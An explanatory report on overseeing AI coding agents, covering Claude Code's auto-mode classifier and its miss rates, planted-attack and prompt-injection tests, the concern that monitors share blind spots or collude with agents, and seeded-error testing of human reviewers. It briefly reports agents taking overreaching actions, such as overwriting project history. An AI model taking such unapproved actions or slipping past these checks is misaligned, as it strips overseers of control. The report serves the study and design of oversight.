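Organisations can reserve a second reviewer for the most serious cases, as MASAI did for high-risk mammograms. Amazon took a similar step after losing orders in an incident involving advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. AI's role in Amazon's outages is disputed. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone later deleted the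 reference.

Two reviewers don't always catch much more than one does. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites one laboratory study in which having two people search reduced the tendency to miss rare targets, and another in which it didn't.

### How auto mode divides the work

Claude Code's auto mode leaves most of these decisions to software. According to Anthropic's documentation, it first applies the user's own rules, which can allow a type of action, forbid it, or require a prompt. Most file reads and most edits within the project folder then go ahead without review, since the user can inspect and reverse the edits later. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier.

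Anthropic's engineering post of March 2026 says the classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. The second reasons at more length, but only about the actions the first has flagged. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of real overreaching actions that got through, from 6.6% to 17%.

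The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations of them. Anthropic left out the explanations so that a persuasive one could not get an action past the check. Human reviewers usually lack this protection because they read the agent's account of its work along with the work itself.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

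After repeated blocks, auto mode falls back to permission prompts until the user approves an action. This reserves the user's attention for the few moments when something has repeatedly looked wrong. But according to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, so most of these prompts may be false alarms too, and users may learn to approve them. The fallback also doesn't catch dangerous actions that the classifier allows, because only blocks trigger it. To review a particular kind of action every time, the user has to write a rule that requires a prompt.

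### What a quick approval adds to an automated check

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 planted commands, software blocked 800 that people approved, and people refused six that software allowed. Relying on the software without the prompts would therefore have let through six commands that people refused.

| | People refused | People approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
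| Software allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Software alone stopped 89.0% of the commands. Letting either a person or the software stop each command would have raised that to 89.6% (943 commands), so the human check adds about half a percentage point.

If people's errors had been independent of the software's, people would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands the software missed, the same 13.6% they refused overall. That would have brought the total stopped by either to 90.5%. They actually refused six (5.2%), compared with 14.6% of the commands the software blocked. If each command was a separate case, chance alone would produce six or fewer refusals less than 1% of the time. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If the testers saw the same few repeatedly, one or two that looked innocent to everyone could explain the gap.

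The difference between 89.6% and 90.5% is small because people caught so little. The overlap would matter much more with careful reviewers, who would catch more. The table shows how many of the 1,053 commands software and people together would stop. The rates for careful reviewers are invented.

| Human review | Share of the software's misses caught | Stopped by either |
|---|---|---|
| Quick approval, as measured | 5.2% | 89.6% |
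| Quick approval, if errors were independent | 13.6% | 90.5% |
| Careful review, many errors shared | 40% | 93.4% |
| Careful review, few errors shared | 80% | 97.8% |

The experiment therefore shows that quick approvals add almost nothing to a good classifier. It doesn't show how much careful review would add, but careful review may add more because real users know what they meant. When the classifier mistakes a vague request for permission, a user who reads the command can tell whether they meant to allow it.

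### Why people and software miss the same faults

Some faults are hard for both people and software to catch. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that lesions radiologists find difficult to diagnose on a mammogram are also difficult for AI, and predicts that clinicians and models will fail together on ambiguous or unusual cases. Similarly, a routine-looking command that runs a harmful script is hard for either to catch if they see only the command.

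*Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes that hospitals measure this overlap by checking whether their clinicians and their AI make mistakes on the same cases. A hospital can do this only for cases where it can establish the right answer, and it would have to repeat the check after every change to the system. The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has tried it in a working clinic.

Adding more software helps to the extent that the programs make different mistakes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. For all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also have added up across the systems.

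The gap between catching plain errors and catching omissions seems to be smaller for people than for AI judges. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) points out that physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues caught both at about the same low rate, roughly a quarter to a third. This suggests a sensible division of work, in which software checks what a document contains and a person looks mainly for what it leaves out. The comparison is only indicative, since the physicians and the AI judges worked on different tasks.

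Agreement between similar models is weak evidence that an output is right. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes this point about its own experiment, whose configurations all came from one model family. An agent and the classifier that checks it may share blind spots for the same reason.

### Whether software should take over routine approvals

People who want software to handle routine approvals point to how human reviewers behave in practice. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, says that people asked to approve an agent's actions repeatedly start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He prefers limits on what each agent can do, combined with "accountability end to end". Amazon's logs record which agent acted and on whose behalf, and whoever deployed the agent is responsible for the damage even if nobody approved the step that caused it. The Next Web's article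 on Brandwine's argument describes similar views at Google and IBM.

This fits with Amazon's decision to add reviews by senior engineers. Brandwine objects to asking people for the same approval many times a day, which is different from asking a senior engineer to examine a few important changes.

In his response to Anthropic's announcement, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people for constant approvals. But he points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. How much harm that does depends partly on how much more work people give their agents. At the rates in the experiment, auto mode would have to receive about eight times as many dangerous commands as people approving quickly before it let through the same number. If real users are more careful than the paid testers were, the margin is smaller.

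Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 such attacks, each tried ten times, and none succeeded against its models in auto mode. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack disguised as a normal step in installing software. The test is also weak evidence about the classifier, which had almost nothing to stop because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without permission checks.

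Willison would rather give agents no access to data or tools that could do serious harm. This works even if nobody notices an attack, but it also rules out some useful work.

Other critics fear that people will lose track of what AI systems are doing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI companies oversee their internal agents. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, after other software has filtered and summarised the flags. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that people had to read, reading them all at that rate would take almost two years. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the safety lab Apollo Research, also warn that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they check, or even collude with them.

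Supporters of human oversight and supporters of automated oversight accuse each other of obscuring who is responsible. IBM has warned that putting a person in the loop amounts to "liability laundering", because the person takes the blame for a system they can't control. Futurium's *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post, makes the same accusation against automated oversight, which uses the same kind of models whose failures made oversight necessary. Either accusation can be true. Naming an owner, as Amazon does, makes it clearer whom to hold responsible but doesn't help that person prevent the damage.

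Mitchell and colleagues would keep people involved and redesign agents around what reviewers need. Anthropic's position is similar for the most dangerous actions. It recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on, and its engineering post says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review there. They disagree about the many routine approvals. The evidence from the experiment makes quick approvals hard to defend, provided that the classifier is as accurate in real work as it was in tests.

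### Planting errors to test reviewers

An organisation that relies on human review needs to know what share of faults its reviewers catch. Ordinary records don't show this, because a fault that everyone missed isn't recorded until it does harm. The organisation can estimate the share by seeding the outputs with known errors and counting how many the reviewers find.

The best-known system is threat image projection, which airports use to insert stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of real luggage. Screeners learn immediately afterwards whether they caught one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that, under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum score have to retrain and pass a test before they resume work. American clinical laboratories have to take a similar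 test, in which they process samples whose results the organisers know but do not disclose.

A good score can mean the fake threats are easy to spot. At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they judged that 34% either had a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. Screeners who learn to look for such flaws can score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

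Seeded errors might also keep reviewers alert by making faults less rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested this with students who searched for a letter T among similar shapes. Only 10% of the ordinary searches contained a T. When the researchers mixed in extra searches that always contained a T, and told the students afterwards where the T was, the students found more targets in the ordinary searches, with no increase in false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, students found 75.6% of targets with the extra searches and 68.0% without them.

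The benefit was narrow. When all the extra searches contained one kind of target, students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often, which suggested that they were not searching more thoroughly. A company that seeds only obvious file deletions may therefore train its reviewers to notice nothing else. It needs to vary the seeds and include omissions, and real incidents are a good source of both.

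The share of seeded targets was also large. In the first experiment, the researchers added 50 seeded searches to 250 ordinary ones, increasing the work by 20%. Only 25 of the ordinary searches contained a T, so two thirds of all the targets were seeded. An employer who adds one seeded error per 1,000 outputs can still measure performance over time, but has little reason to expect the same gain in alertness.

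Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to plant flaws throughout their agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden way into the system, and to report the share that gets past both software and people. If a company gives reviewers only the planted flaws that software has already flagged, it tests the reviewers but not the software. Suppose software flags 80% of the planted flaws and reviewers stop 70% of those. The reviewers score 70%, but software and reviewers together stop only 56%.

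Apollo Research has run tests of this kind on the automated checks in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode in response, the mode missed 7% of Apollo's artificial attacks, down from 12%. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers who handle what such monitors flag. They also caution that seeded tests probably overstate detection rates, because people and models behave differently when they suspect a test.

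### How many seeded errors are enough

Small tests give very uncertain results. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 seeded errors, their catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%. The table shows how the interval narrows as the number of seeded errors grows.

| Seeded errors caught | Catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 55–100% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 78–97% |
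| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82–95% |
| 450 of 500 | 90% | 87–92% |

If the same reviewers catch 41 of 50 seeded errors the next quarter, the drop could easily be chance, though their manager may conclude that standards have slipped. Comparisons between individuals are even less reliable. A reviewer who catches all ten of their seeded errors could still have a true catch rate of 69%, so ranking colleagues on so few would be unfair.

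The overall catch rate can also hide a weakness in catching one kind of fault. If ten of the 50 seeds were omissions and reviewers caught seven, the interval for omissions would run from 35% to 93%. An organisation that cares about a particular kind of fault has to plant enough of that kind to measure how often reviewers catch it. The intervals are also valid only if every seed is a separate test. Fifty copies of the same mistake, or fifty seeds that all went to one reviewer, would reveal much less about the process as a whole.

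### Measures that belong together

A high catch rate can come from good judgement, a lot of time, or rejecting nearly everything. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) illustrates the effect of time. An AI reviewer checked short financial briefs, some of which contained one deliberately planted wrong figure. It caught about a third of the errors when it could look up only one figure, and all of them when it could look up nine. The experiment did not involve people, but a human reviewer's catch rate also means little unless we know how long the reviewer spent.

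Organisations should therefore collect several measures for the same outputs and the same period. Each can mislead when read alone.

| Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Uptake | People can open a tool every time and ignore what it shows |
| Catch rate | A reviewer who rejects everything catches every fault |
| Wrongful rejections | A reviewer who accepts everything has none |
| Appropriate overrides | The share is high when most warnings are false, even if people dismiss the true ones as well |
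| Time | A long review may mean careful reading, a confusing screen or an abandoned window |
| Outcomes | Serious harm is rare, may appear late and has many causes |

Response time needs to be measured carefully, because a process can be fast at one point and slow at another. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The agent's run did not end until two and a half hours after the review began. A company that recorded only how quickly reviews began would have counted this as a success.

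Suppose a hospital makes a voluntary checking tool compulsory and measures the results by deliberately planting errors. Suppose also that faults get through whenever nobody uses the tool. All the figures are invented.

| | Voluntary | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake | 40% | 100% |
| Seeded errors caught when the tool is used | 70% | 30% |
| Seeded errors caught overall | 28% | 30% |
| Good outputs wrongly rejected | 2% | 5% |
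| Time per use | 90 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Average time per output | 36 seconds | 40 seconds |

The manager who tracks uptake reports a large improvement, while the one who tracks the catch rate among users reports a sharp drop. Overall, the hospital catches slightly more faults, though confirming the difference would take thousands of seeded faults. Checking also takes a little more time, and the hospital rejects more than twice as many good outputs. Unless the extra faults are very serious, the hospital would probably do better to find out why people who used to catch 70% of faults now catch 30%.
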